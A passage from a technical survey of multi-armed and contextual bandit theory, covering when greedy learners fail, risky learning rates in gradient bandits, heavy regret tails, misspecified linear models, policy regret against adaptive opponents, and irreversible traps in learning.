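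smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ × 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] ≥ λ₀

where the indicator 1{…} keeps only the contexts on one side of the plane. It follows that greedy plays each arm with probability at least λ₀/x_max² in every round, where x_max is the length of the longest possible context. In the example with two types of reader, λ₀ is 1/2 and x_max is 1, which gives the correct share of one half. The variation within each arm's data is also enough for ordinary regression to recover the weights. With two arms, and a further condition that few contexts lie close to the true boundary between the arms, greedy's regret grows only as ln T. No algorithm can improve on that rate.

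The condition is easy to break. Bastani and colleagues point out that it fails if an arm's reward includes a constant that is the same for everyone. Including the constant adds a 1 to every context, so some plane has all the contexts on one side. This happens, for example, when one headline appeals more to all readers. A few unlucky results can make that headline look worse for everyone, and greedy then stops showing it. The running example is the extreme case, in which the constant is the only context.

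For settings without covariate diversity or with more than two arms, Bastani and colleagues could prove only that greedy succeeds with some probability. Their lower bound on this probability rises with the amount of initial data and falls with noise and the number of arms. So they proposed Greedy-First, which starts out greedy and, after an initial period, checks in every round whether each arm's data still vary enough in all directions. If not, it switches permanently to an algorithm that explores. Under standard assumptions, Greedy-First has logarithmic regret with or without covariate diversity. With two arms and diverse contexts, it probably never switches. The test depends on λ₀, which the user usually doesn't know and has to estimate from the first rounds.

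Kannan and colleagues studied how little variation in the features is enough for greedy to do well. In their model, an adversary picks the features of every option in every round, and a little normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is then added to each feature. If all options share one set of d weights, each choice gives information about every option, so greedy needs no initial data. With high probability, its regret over T rounds is then at most about √(Td)/σ², ignoring logarithmic factors.

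If each option has its own weights, greedy needs a warm start, because it may never try an option that looks bad at first. The number of warm-up trials it needs doesn't depend on T, but grows as the noise or an option's weights shrink. Kannan and colleagues constructed instances on which greedy with too few warm-up trials has linear regret with constant probability.

The factor of 1/σ² makes the bound weak when the noise is small. With ten features and a σ of 0.1, the bound takes about 100,000 rounds to fall below one unit of reward per round, even ignoring constants and logarithms. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) gives a stronger comparison for Bayesian regret. When the contexts are diverse enough, greedy almost matches the best rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem.

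The theory of decoys explains these results. Slivkins and colleagues show that if each arm's features take enough different values, independently of the other arms, then the rewards of any policy determine all the weights, so no decoy can exist. But suppose one arm has a feature that no other arm shares, the arm's context never changes, and the feature's true weight makes the arm the best choice for everyone. Then a function with the opposite weight is a decoy. If greedy starts with that weight, it never plays the arm and so never corrects the weight. A new product of an unfamiliar kind could be in this position. In contextual problems where the only known structure is that similar cases have similar rewards, almost all instances have decoys.

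### A learning rate that is too high

Some learners explore in every round and still get stuck. The stochastic gradient bandit is a simple relative of the policy-gradient methods used in deep reinforcement learning. It keeps a score for each arm, starting at 0, and plays each arm with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. With two arms, if it plays an arm that had probability p and receives the reward r, it adds η(1 − p)r to that arm's score and subtracts the same amount from the other's, where η is the learning rate. Every arm keeps some chance of being played, but that chance can become too small to matter.

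Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, found the learning rate at which this learner loses its guarantee. For two arms with a gap of Δ and rewards between −1 and 1, they proved that

expected regret ≤ ln(1 + 4ηΔT) / (2η) + Δ / (2η(Δ − ηC))

as long as ηC is less than Δ. C depends only on η and is slightly above 1 when η is small. In the running example, with η at 0.05, the bound is about 74 over 10,000 rounds, a tenth of UCB1's 737. But UCB1 needs no information about the gap, and here the user must know that the gap is more than about 0.05.

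The proof tracks the odds of playing the worse arm, which start at 1. The better arm's higher rewards push the odds down at a rate proportional to ηΔ. Noise pushes them up at a rate proportional to η², because the odds depend exponentially on the scores, so an unlucky step raises them more than an equally large lucky step lowers them. If η is below the gap Δ, the odds fall on average. Since they can't fall below 0, this limits how long the learner can keep playing the worse arm often.

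If η is above the gap, this argument no longer holds, and Baudry and colleagues found an instance on which the learner fails. The better arm gives a reward of 1 or −1 with a mean of Δ, and the other arm always gives 0. A streak of early losses can make the better arm's probability so small that the learner probably won't play it again during the run. Over 10,000 rounds with η at 0.5, this happens once the better arm has about 11 more losses than wins. With a gap of 0.1, the better arm wins 55% of the time, and the chance that it ever falls that far behind is about 11%. With η at 0.05, it would need about 110 more losses than wins, which has a chance of less than one in a billion.

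On this instance, regret grows at least as fast as T^(1 − λ/η), ignoring logarithms, where λ is very close to the gap when the gap is small. This lower bound is about √T if η is twice the gap and about T^0.8 if η is five times the gap.

Baudry and colleagues also ran the learner 10,000 times on a problem with a gap of 0.1, in which both arms gave rewards of 1 or −1. They counted a run as failed if it had higher regret than choosing at random.

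| Learning rate | Failed runs after 5,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

These failures are easy to miss because a higher learning rate reduces regret in the runs that succeed, where regret is roughly proportional to 1/η. An engineer who compares learning rates of 0.05 and 0.2 over ten runs of 20,000 rounds each has about a 69% chance of seeing no failures at 0.2. The higher rate then looks better, although the learner no longer has logarithmic regret on every instance with this gap.

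An engineer cannot tell from a proof of convergence whether a learner will get stuck along the way. *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that the stochastic gradient bandit eventually settles on the best arm at any constant learning rate. But at high rates it can stay on a plateau for a long time, and the theorem sets no limit on how much it loses in the meantime.

A user who doesn't know the gap can set the learning rate η from the number of rounds, T. Baudry and colleagues show that for two arms, η = √(ln T/T), or about 0.03 for 10,000 rounds, keeps regret at most on the order of √(T ln T) whatever the gap.

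Adding arms lowers the safe rate further. The update to the best arm's score is the same with one rival or a hundred equally bad ones, so the learner commits too early unless η shrinks as the number of arms grows. Baudry and colleagues conjecture that the threshold for K arms is about 2Δ/K. In their test with ten arms and a smallest gap of 0.1, regret was logarithmic at rates of 0.01 and 0.02 but not at 0.05, which is safe with two arms. A team that adds eight options to a working two-option system can therefore lose the guarantee if it keeps the same learning rate.

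Even 2Δ/K may be too high for some run lengths. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time version of the learner on a problem with two nearly equal good arms and many bad ones. While the learner is eliminating the bad arms, the scores of both good arms rise. Unless η is as small as about Δ², the learner in effect picks one of the two at random, and its regret is linear. This result requires the number of arms to be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it doesn't cover very long runs with few arms. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), also in continuous time, derives a threshold for logarithmic regret that, like the conjectured one, is inversely proportional to the number of arms.

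Lattimore's *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) bounds the regret of the ordinary round-by-round version with any number of arms. The bound is of order K × ln K × ln T / η, provided that η is at most Δ²/(120 × D × ln(TK)), where D is the largest gap. Because this limit on η shrinks as T grows, the bound grows at least as fast as (ln T)². With ten arms, a smallest gap of 0.1, a largest gap of 1 and 10,000 rounds, the limit on η is about 0.000007. No score can then change by more than 0.07 over the run, so the learner is still choosing almost at random at the end.

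## How learners with a guarantee still fail

A learner with a guarantee on its expected regret can still have an occasional run as bad as a greedy learner's worst. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2023) worked out how often this happens to learners whose expected regret matches the Lai-Robbins limit.

### A streak of early failures

KL-UCB, a refinement of UCB, is one of these learners. If an arm has an average reward of p after n plays, its index in round t is the highest mean q for which n × D(p, q) is at most ln t, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

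If the better arm in the running example keeps returning 0, its index after n failures is 1 − t^(−1/n), while the worse arm's index settles slightly above 0.5. KL-UCB therefore doesn't play the better arm again until about round 2^n. The eleventh play comes around round 1,000 and the fourteenth around round 8,200. The chance that the first 13 plays all fail is 0.4^13, or about 7 in a million, and such a streak adds more than 800 to the regret.

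Greedy can get stuck after a single failure, so it gets stuck in at least 20% of runs, however long they are. Spoiling a run of T rounds for KL-UCB takes a streak of about log₂ T failures, which has a probability of about T^(−1.32).

Fan and Glynn proved a general version for learners that reach the Lai-Robbins limit on every instance of a class. If the rewards are normally distributed with a known variance,

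P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for any x between a small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. The sign ≈ means that the ratio of the logarithms of the two sides tends to 1, so the result fixes the power of x but not the constant in front. The chance of regret proportional to T is then roughly 1/T.

If a learner's expected regret over T rounds is about ln T, the probability that its regret exceeds cT can be at most about ln T/(cT). Otherwise, those runs alone would push the average above ln T. Learners whose expected regret matches the Lai-Robbins lower bound come close to this maximum.

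Average regret can be low even when a few runs have very large regret. When rewards are normally distributed, the regret in most runs follows a bell curve whose standard deviation grows as √(ln T). But Fan and Glynn showed that the average squared regret grows almost as fast as T, so the standard deviation over all runs grows almost as fast as √T. A few runs cause this difference, and a test with 100 repetitions would probably miss them.

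### Why an efficient learner can't notice its mistake

The proof compares two instances that differ only in arm 1. In the first, arm 1 is the best arm, with mean μ₁. In the second, its mean is z, which is below arm 2's mean, μ₂.

In the second instance, a learner at the Lai-Robbins limit plays arm 1 only about ln T / D(z, μ₂) times and arm 2 in nearly all other rounds. Now suppose that the learner faces the first instance, but arm 1's first n rewards happen to look like those of an arm with mean z. This has a chance of about e^(−n × D(z, μ₁)). The learner sees the same rewards as in the second instance, so it behaves the same way and neglects the best arm. With n = ln T / D(z, μ₂), the chance is

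T^(−D(z, μ₁) / D(z, μ₂))

Statisticians call this argument a change of measure because it computes the probability of an event in one instance from its probability in another. It works for every z below μ₂, so the real chance is at least the largest bound that any such z gives. With normal rewards and a gap of 0.1, the exponent is −4 if z is 0.1 below μ₂, −1.21 if it is 1 below and −1.02 if it is 10 below. The exponent approaches −1 as z falls, so the most likely cause of a disaster is a few very low early rewards. Rewards of 0 or 1 can't average less than 0, so in the running example the exponent gets no closer to −1 than −1.32.

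A learner rarely fails by overrating the worse arm. It plays that arm in most rounds of a bad run, so the arm's rewards would have to average above its true mean over a number of plays proportional to T, and the chance of this falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn showed that in runs with large regret, the worse arm's average is almost always close to its true mean.

The exponent for 0-or-1 rewards is close to −1 when the gap is small, such as −1.03 for means of 0.51 and 0.50. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, studied classes of rewards that don't follow a formula with one unknown parameter. They showed that the class of all rewards within fixed limits lacks the property that forces an exponent of exactly −1. For rewards that take finitely many values, they found the exact exponent for a generalized KL-UCB.

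Fan and Glynn also simulated KL-UCB on arms with rewards of 0 or 1. The worse arm had a mean of 0.4 and the better one a mean of 0.475, 0.5 or 0.525. The runs lasted between 3,400 and 10,000 rounds. The measured exponents came close to the predicted −1.26, −1.36 and −1.46. At 10,000 rounds, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the probability of failure by a factor of 2.5, so these results are better for comparing learners than for estimating how likely a failure is.

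### Noise that the learner doesn't expect

If the tail exponent rises even slightly above −1, bad runs, though still rare, happen often enough to make expected regret grow as a power of T.

KL-UCB for normal rewards requires the variance of the rewards as an input. Fan and Glynn showed that if the user assumes a variance of σ² but the true variance is σ₀², the probability that regret exceeds x falls roughly as x^(−σ²/σ₀²). Noisier rewards make a misleading streak more likely, so when the true variance is higher than assumed, expected regret over T rounds grows at least about as fast as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²). The same holds for Thompson sampling designed for normal rewards.

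Correlation over time has a similar effect. In one of their models, each reward from an arm equals a constant plus β times that arm's previous reward plus fresh noise. Even if the user sets the overall variance correctly, the exponent is at least −(1 − β)/(1 + β). Bad rewards cluster here, so ten in a row provide less evidence than ten independent rewards, but the learner treats them as independent.

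| Departure from the learner's assumptions | Tail exponent | Expected regret grows at least about as fast as |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | ln T |
| True variance 1.5 times the assumed one | −0.67 | T^0.33 |
| True variance 4 times the assumed one | −0.25 | T^0.75 |
| Correlation β = 0.3 | −0.54 | T^0.46 |
| Correlation β = 0.6 | −0.25 | T^0.75 |
| Correlation β = 0.9 | −0.05 | T^0.95 |

Fan and Glynn simulated all of these cases with a gap of 0.1 and an assumed variance of 1, and the measured exponents approached the predicted ones.

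Even slight misspecification is harmful in the long run, but the harm can take very long to matter. If the true variance is 10% higher than assumed, the lower bound on regret grows as T^0.09, which, ignoring constants, overtakes ln T only after about 10^17 rounds. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the bound grows as √T, which is 100 after 10,000 rounds.

Rewards of 0 or 1 can also be correlated. Suppose the best arm succeeds 80% of the time and the second-best 70%. With independent rewards, KL-UCB's exponent is −1.34. If the best arm instead succeeds 85% of the time after a success and 60% after a failure, its average is still 80%, but the exponent is −0.76.

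In these models, an arm's reward sequence advances only when the learner plays that arm. If a bad spell passed with time instead, it might be over before the learner tried the arm again, and the effect should be weaker.

### The price of exploring more

Fan and Glynn's repair divides the divergence in KL-UCB's index by 1 + b, which makes the learner explore about 1 + b times as much. The regret distribution's tail then falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)), and expected regret rises by a factor of 1 + b. With b = 1, it takes 26 failures in a row instead of 13 to keep KL-UCB away from the better arm until round 8,200 of the running example. The chance of that is about one in 22 billion. The Lai-Robbins figure for expected regret doubles from 45 to 90.

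Fan and Glynn proved that this lighter tail requires more regret. Any learner whose tail exponent is −(1 + b) or lower on every instance must have at least 1 + b times the Lai-Robbins regret.

The extra exploration also protects against underestimating the noise. For normal rewards, expected regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed variance. If the standard deviation might be 20% higher than measured, the learner needs 1.44 times as much exploration.

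UCB1 already has a large margin of this kind, because its bonus is twice as wide as the Lai-Robbins limit requires. This corresponds to b = 3, so the tail of its regret distribution falls at least as fast as x^(−4). The exploration that makes UCB1 look wasteful on average therefore also makes very large regret rare.

In simulations of 7,000 rounds with b set to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the measured exponents approached −1, −1.25, −1.5 and −1.75. Fan and Glynn also simulated the repair on correlated rewards with β up to 0.45, and it brought the exponent slightly below −1.1 in each case. At β = 0.45, this took 2.9 times the usual exploration. They proved that the repair works under correlation only for rewards that take finitely many values, so the evidence for this model comes from the simulations.

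*Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) gives the price in another form for normal rewards. If a learner plays the worse arm about g times in a long run, its chance of a catastrophic run is at least about

e^(−g × gap² / (2σ²))

The paper's own learner, EL-F, achieves this. In its bad runs, about g samples of the best arm underestimate its value by the size of the gap. With a gap of 0.1 and a variance of 0.25, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000 if the learner plays the worse arm about 460 times. Every further 115 plays add 11.5 to the regret and make a catastrophe ten times less likely.

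### Giving up logarithmic regret

For any fixed b, the chance of regret proportional to T still falls only as a power of T. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, proved that this is unavoidable for learners with logarithmic regret on every instance. For that chance to fall exponentially with some power of T, expected regret must grow as a power of T on at least one instance.

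They found that such a learner can still have worst-case regret of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. They replaced the usual bonus, σ√(η ln T / n), with

σ√(ηT ln T) / n

where η is a setting that controls how much the learner explores. The new bonus is wider by a factor of √(T/n), so the learner explores both arms for at least about √T rounds before it favours one. Later the bonus shrinks faster than the usual one. With two arms, the chance of regret proportional to T falls exponentially with √T, and no learner with worst-case regret of order √T can do better than that.

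A bonus proportional to 1/n in effect compares total rewards instead of averages. If two arms have had n plays each, their averages differ by more than 2c/n exactly when their totals differ by more than 2c. The rule that alternates between two arms until their totals differ by a multiple of √T, and then plays the leader, also compares totals. In the running example, this rule picks the wrong arm about once in 130,000 runs of 10,000 rounds. In runs of a million rounds, the chance is about one in 10^51, compared with about one in 85 million for KL-UCB. This lower risk comes with a regret more than four times the Lai-Robbins figure over the million rounds.

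The new bonus also works when the assumed noise level is too low. This error has the same effect as choosing a smaller η, and the new learner's regret keeps its exponential tail and √T rate for any positive η. With the usual bonus, a very small η makes worst-case regret almost linear.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested the idea in 5,000 runs of 500 rounds each, with normally distributed rewards that had a standard deviation of 1. When the two arms had means of 0.2 and 0.8, the usual UCB and Thompson sampling had a cluster of runs with a total reward of about 100, which is what the worse arm earns over a whole run. The new bonus produced almost no such runs. On a four-armed problem with means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, average regret depended heavily on the exploration setting.

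| Exploration setting | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB with the usual bonus | 61 | 51 | 40 | 31 |
| Thompson sampling | 59 | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| UCB with the new bonus | 29 | 39 | 61 | 90 |

The setting is the multiplier on the bonus or, for Thompson sampling, the assumed standard deviation. The usual bonus needs a setting of about 1.4 to reach the Lai-Robbins limit on such rewards, so it explores too little in all four columns. The new bonus does best at the setting where the usual one does worst, but at a setting of 0.8 it loses almost three times as much as the usual one. A user still has to choose the setting well, although a poor choice is much less likely to cause a very large loss with the new bonus.

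Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, show that if a learner's expected regret on each fixed instance may grow as T^β, where T is the length of the run, the chance of regret above x can be as small as e^(−T^β), ignoring logarithmic factors. This requires knowing T in advance. Otherwise the smallest achievable chance is e^(−x^β), which is much larger when x is far below T, because a learner that doesn't know T has explored only about x^β times by round x and may already be stuck on a worse option.

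*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the study of regret tails to problems in which each attempt takes many steps. Its proof separates out the runs in which the learner's estimates of how the environment responds to its actions are off by more than the bonus allows, and bounds regret in the remaining runs.

### Linear models that are slightly wrong

A learner can also fail, even without bad luck, because it makes a wrong assumption about how the arms are related. A learner for linear bandits, for example, uses its estimated weights to predict the rewards of arms it has hardly tried.

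*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that any learner with the optimal regret rate on truly linear problems has linear regret on some problem where a single arm departs from the linear model. The proof starts from a linear problem with about √T arms. An optimal learner can make only about √T plays of inferior arms on this problem, so it tries some arms very few times. If one of those arms departs from the model and is actually the best, the learner plays it too rarely to find out.

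Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, measured the cost when every arm may depart from the model by up to ε. With d features, K arms and T rounds, their algorithm satisfies

expected regret ≤ C × [√(dT ln(KT)) + εT√d × ln T]

for some constant C. The first term is sublinear, but the second is a cost of about ε√d in every round, and it never goes away.

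The factor √d comes from extrapolation. The algorithm tests a small, carefully chosen set of arms and fits the weights to the results, so small errors on the tested arms can add up when it predicts the reward of another arm. With 100 features and no noise, testing about 630 arms is enough, however many arms there are. But if ε is 0.01, the algorithm is guaranteed only to choose an arm whose reward is within about 0.3 of the best.

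On some problems, no learner can avoid this factor, up to logarithms. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a problem in which one arm has a reward slightly above ε, all the others have zero reward, and a linear model fits every arm to within ε. The learner sees only zeros until it happens to try the rewarding arm, so the features don't help it find that arm. With 100 features, 20,001 arms, an ε of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, every learner has an expected regret of at least 112 on some such problem.

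An example by Lattimore and colleagues shows that in contextual problems, LinUCB, the usual UCB rule for linear rewards, can lose far more than ε√d per round. The example has two features, with true weights of 0.5 and −0.5. In the first half of the run, the learner has only one option per round, which alternates between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The linear model predicts rewards of 0.5ε and −0.5ε, but modelling errors of −ε and ε make the actual rewards −0.5ε and 0.5ε. The learner therefore concludes that the weights are −0.5 and 0.5, with the signs reversed.

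In the second half, the learner chooses between (2, 1), which is worth 0.5, and (0, 0), which is worth 0. It estimates that (2, 1) is worth −0.5, so once its bonus is small enough, it picks (0, 0) in every remaining round and learns nothing from doing so. With an ε of 0.1, this happens in a run of 600,000 rounds, and the learner loses 0.5 in each of the last 300,000. The error of 0.1 is small compared with the rewards in the second half, but it is twice the model's predicted rewards in the first half.

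Lattimore and colleagues fixed LinUCB by adding a term to the bonus that accounts for the modelling error ε. The regret per round then stays near ε√d, but the user has to know ε. In 2019 they knew of no algorithm for contextual problems that achieved a similar bound without knowing ε.

The harm a modelling error can do depends on its size relative to the gap. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) finds a threshold at about gap/√d, where d is the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors, for problems with at least as many arms as rounds. With 100 features and a gap of 0.1, the threshold is around 0.01. If the error is below the threshold, a suitable algorithm has regret that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. If it is above, regret can grow linearly for every algorithm. If there are more rounds than arms, the learner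 can ignore the features and treat the problem as an ordinary bandit, but its regret then grows in proportion to the number of arms.

If the model's error can be as large for the best arm as for any other, regret must include a term of order εT, where ε is the largest error and T is the number of rounds. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) cites a 2021 lower bound by Bogunovic and Krause for this result. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) instead assumes that each arm's error is at most a fixed fraction of its gap, the difference between its expected reward and the best arm's, so the model is exactly right for the best arm. Regret then grows only as √T, as it would if the model were correct. The proof requires the fraction to be at most 1/(16√d), where d is the number of features, so with 100 features the model has to predict each inferior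 arm's reward to within 1/160 of its gap.

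## Irreversible mistakes and opponents that adapt

A regret bound can mislead even if every assumption in its proof holds, because regret only measures performance relative to a standard. EXP3's bound compares the learner with the best single arm on a table of rewards fixed before the run. But a learner's choices often affect what it faces next. A rival responds to the learner's price, and a robot that breaks its arm has to act with a broken arm from then on. In such cases, a learner can have almost no regret and still do very badly.

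### External regret and policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let the loss in each round depend on everything the learner has done so far. Write f_t(x_1, …, x_t) for the loss in round t, a number between 0 and 1, after the actions x_1 to x_t. The usual measure, external regret, is

max over y of E[Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1), x_t) − f_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1), y)]

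This formula replaces only the current action with y and leaves the history as it was. Policy regret instead compares the learner with what would have happened if it had played y from the start:

E[Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t)] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

External regret and policy regret are equal if losses don't depend on the learner's earlier actions. Otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose there are two arms, and both have a loss of 0 in the first round. In every later round, both have a loss of 1 if the learner chose arm 1 first, and 0 if it chose arm 2 first. A learner that picks its first arm by coin toss has a total loss of 9,999 over 10,000 rounds in half of all runs. Its external regret is zero because the two arms have the same loss in every round. Its expected policy regret is about 5,000 because always playing arm 2 gives a total loss of 0.

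Arora and colleagues use this construction to prove that no learner has sublinear policy regret against every opponent. Any learner plays some arm first with positive probability, and the opponent can punish that choice.

A learner can lower its external regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose that whenever the learner plays a certain arm, the opponent gives every arm a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that always plays that arm has almost no external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) therefore treats external regret as meaningful only when the opponent doesn't react to the learner.

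EXP3 can also fail this way. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that copies EXP3's calculations and sets each arm's loss to the probability that EXP3 would play it. With two arms, the probabilities settle near one half, so EXP3 loses about 0.5 per round. A player that always chose the same arm would have lost little, because the copied calculations would have shifted probability away from that arm, lowering its loss.

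Policy regret can be sublinear if the opponent remembers only the last m actions. A fixed cost for switching between arms, for example, needs a memory of one round. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each choice for a block of τ rounds and then update once, using the block's average loss. Earlier choices affect only the first m rounds of a block, so if R(J) bounds the original learner's external regret over J rounds and τ is greater than m,

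policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

For EXP3 with the best block length, the regret bound grows as T to the power 2/3, where T is the number of rounds. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and an opponent with a memory of one round, the best block length is about 16 and the bound is about 1,880, or 0.19 per round. With a million rounds, the bound falls to 0.04 per round. If the opponent's memory is as long as a block, the theorem gives no bound.

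### How a seller exploits a no-regret buyer

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies an opponent who wants revenue. A seller offers one item per round to a buyer who uses a no-regret learner to choose bids. In one example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter, in random order. The buyer knows the value before bidding and learns separately for each value. A seller who always charges the same price can earn at most 0.25 per round, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds.

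Now suppose the seller accepts only two bids. A bid of 0 wins nothing, and a bid of 1 wins the item. Winning is free in the first 5,000 rounds and costs 1 in the last 5,000. For each value, the learner mostly plays the bid with the higher total gain so far.

- When the value is 1, the buyer bids 1 in every round, since the price never exceeds the value.
- When the value is 1/2, each purchase gains 1/2 in the first half of the run and loses 1/2 in the second. The total stays above zero until the last round, so the buyer keeps buying.
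- When the value is 1/4, each purchase gains 1/4 and later loses 3/4, so the buyer stops at about round 6,667.

The seller earns about 3,333, a third more than with the best fixed price. The buyer has no regret, because for each value no fixed bid would have done better. But a buyer that stopped bidding once the price exceeded the value would have kept about 1,250 more. External regret doesn't include this loss because it compares the learner only with fixed bids.

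The trick works on any learner that almost never plays an arm whose total reward is far behind the best total so far. Braverman and colleagues call such learners mean-based, and they include common versions of EXP3. They proved that, by offering more bids, a seller can extract nearly the whole value of the item, about 5,000 in the example, from any mean-based buyer. The same auction works for any distribution of the buyer's values.

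If the buyer never bids above the item's value, the seller's advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear. In the example, a scheme that initially refuses low bids still earns about 2,917. Braverman and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that most advertisers' bids on Bing are consistent with no-regret learning. That doesn't show that those advertisers use mean-based learners or that anyone has exploited them.

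The paper fixes this with a learner that also has low regret compared with bidding as if the item were worth less. Against this learner, the seller's total revenue can exceed that of the best fixed price by at most an amount sublinear in the number of rounds.

### Swap regret

The problem also arises outside auctions. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare an opponent's earnings with the Stackelberg value, the most the opponent could earn per round by announcing a fixed mix of actions and letting the learner respond as well as possible. Under mild conditions on the game, any opponent can earn about this much against a no-regret learner. Against a mean-based learner with three or more actions, the opponent can sometimes earn much more.

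Hartline (2026) works through a game of this kind in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. Each cell of the table gives the opponent's payoff followed by the learner's, with a small bonus set here to 0.1.

| Opponent plays | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. But suppose the opponent plays Up for 5,000 rounds and then Down for 5,000, while the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The learner plays Left in the first half, and Left's total reaches 500. After 500 rounds of Down, that total has fallen to 0 and the learner switches to Right. Mid is the best response to Down, but its total is still about −4,500 from the first half and doesn't recover until the end of the run. The learner therefore plays Right for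 the remaining 4,500 rounds, and the opponent earns 9,000.

The learner's total payoff is 0, which no single action would have beaten, so its external regret is zero. Its swap regret is large. Swap regret compares the learner with every rule that replaces each of its actions with another:

swap regret = max over φ of Σ [reward of φ(a_t) − reward of a_t]

Here φ is any such rule, and a_t is the action the learner took in round t. Replacing Right with Mid would have gained 4,500. A learner with sublinear swap regret would have detected this soon after the switch, because it compares Right with the other actions over only the rounds in which it played Right.

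Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent can't beat the Stackelberg value by an amount that grows linearly with the number of rounds if the learner has sublinear swap regret. The same holds for any no-regret learner that has only two actions, and for any no-regret learner in a game where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number. Braverman's buyer had only two bids, but the two-action result doesn't cover it because its private value changed from round to round.

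Standard methods can turn any no-regret learner into one with sublinear swap regret, but an opponent can still gain much more than the regret that remains. Hartline gives a game in which a swap regret of r per round can let the opponent earn r/ε more per round than the Stackelberg value, where ε is a small payoff difference. If ε is 0.01, the opponent can earn an extra 0.5 per round from a regret of only 0.005. Games with private information, or with several moves per round, require a stronger guarantee than low swap regret.

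An opponent that adapts may also exploit a group of learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers several sellers on a marketplace whose owner wants to profit from their pricing algorithms. Even if each seller's algorithm has sublinear swap regret, the owner may gain by changing strategy over time. Collina and colleagues designed algorithms that prevent this when all the sellers use them, but in every round the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast algorithm can provide the same protection in all games.

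### Two doors

Even without an opponent, a single choice can determine all of a learner's later rewards. Suppose a learner stands in a hallway with two doors and receives a reward of 0.5 for each round it stays there. The reward is 1 per round behind one door and 0 behind the other. The learner can't come back through either door, and nothing in the hallway shows which is which.

There are two instances, one for each position of the good door. Waiting gives a reward of 0.5 per round in both. Going through a given door gives 1 per round in one instance and 0 in the other. Whatever the learner does, its expected rewards in the two instances therefore add up to 1 per round, or 10,000 over 10,000 rounds. Someone who knew the good door would collect 10,000 in each instance. The learner's regrets in the two instances add up to 10,000, so its regret is at least 5,000 in one of them.

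In a bandit problem, a learner that samples a bad arm loses the gap in reward for that round and can then return to a better arm. Here the learner can get information only by going through a door, and that choice is final. A learner that never tries a door has linear regret in both instances, and one that tries a door has linear regret in at least one. External regret does not reflect this loss. A learner that goes through the bad door in the first round has an external regret of only 1, because all actions behind that door give the same reward.

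Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same argument with a learner that earns 1 per round until it takes a wrong action, after which it earns 0 forever. Kosoy calls the state it ends up in a trap. Most regret bounds for problems with states rely on assumptions that remove traps or ignore them:

- **Resets.** The learner returns to the start after each episode. If the 10,000 rounds consist of 100 episodes of 100 rounds, a wrong door costs 100 once, and the learner then knows which door to take.
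- **Recoverability.** The learner can get back from any mistake at a limited cost. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives an example with one starting state and two final states in which learning can be impossible, and then uses a common form of this assumption, called weak communication, to rule out such cases.
- **A standard that forgives past errors.** Regret compares the learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. A learner behind the bad door then counts as successful.

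Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for the forgiving standard eventually enter every trap they encounter if the class of environments is general enough. For example, an epsilon-greedy learner with two actions and ε at 0.1 has at least a 5% chance of picking the fatal action in each round. It has a 99% chance of entering the trap within 100 rounds, even if the safe action has given a high reward every time.

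Another approach gives the learner a policy known to be safe. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the closest results of this kind also assume that the learner periodically resets and can observe the safety costs.

### Asking for help

A person who knows which door is good can solve the problem with one answer. The difficulty is knowing when to ask.

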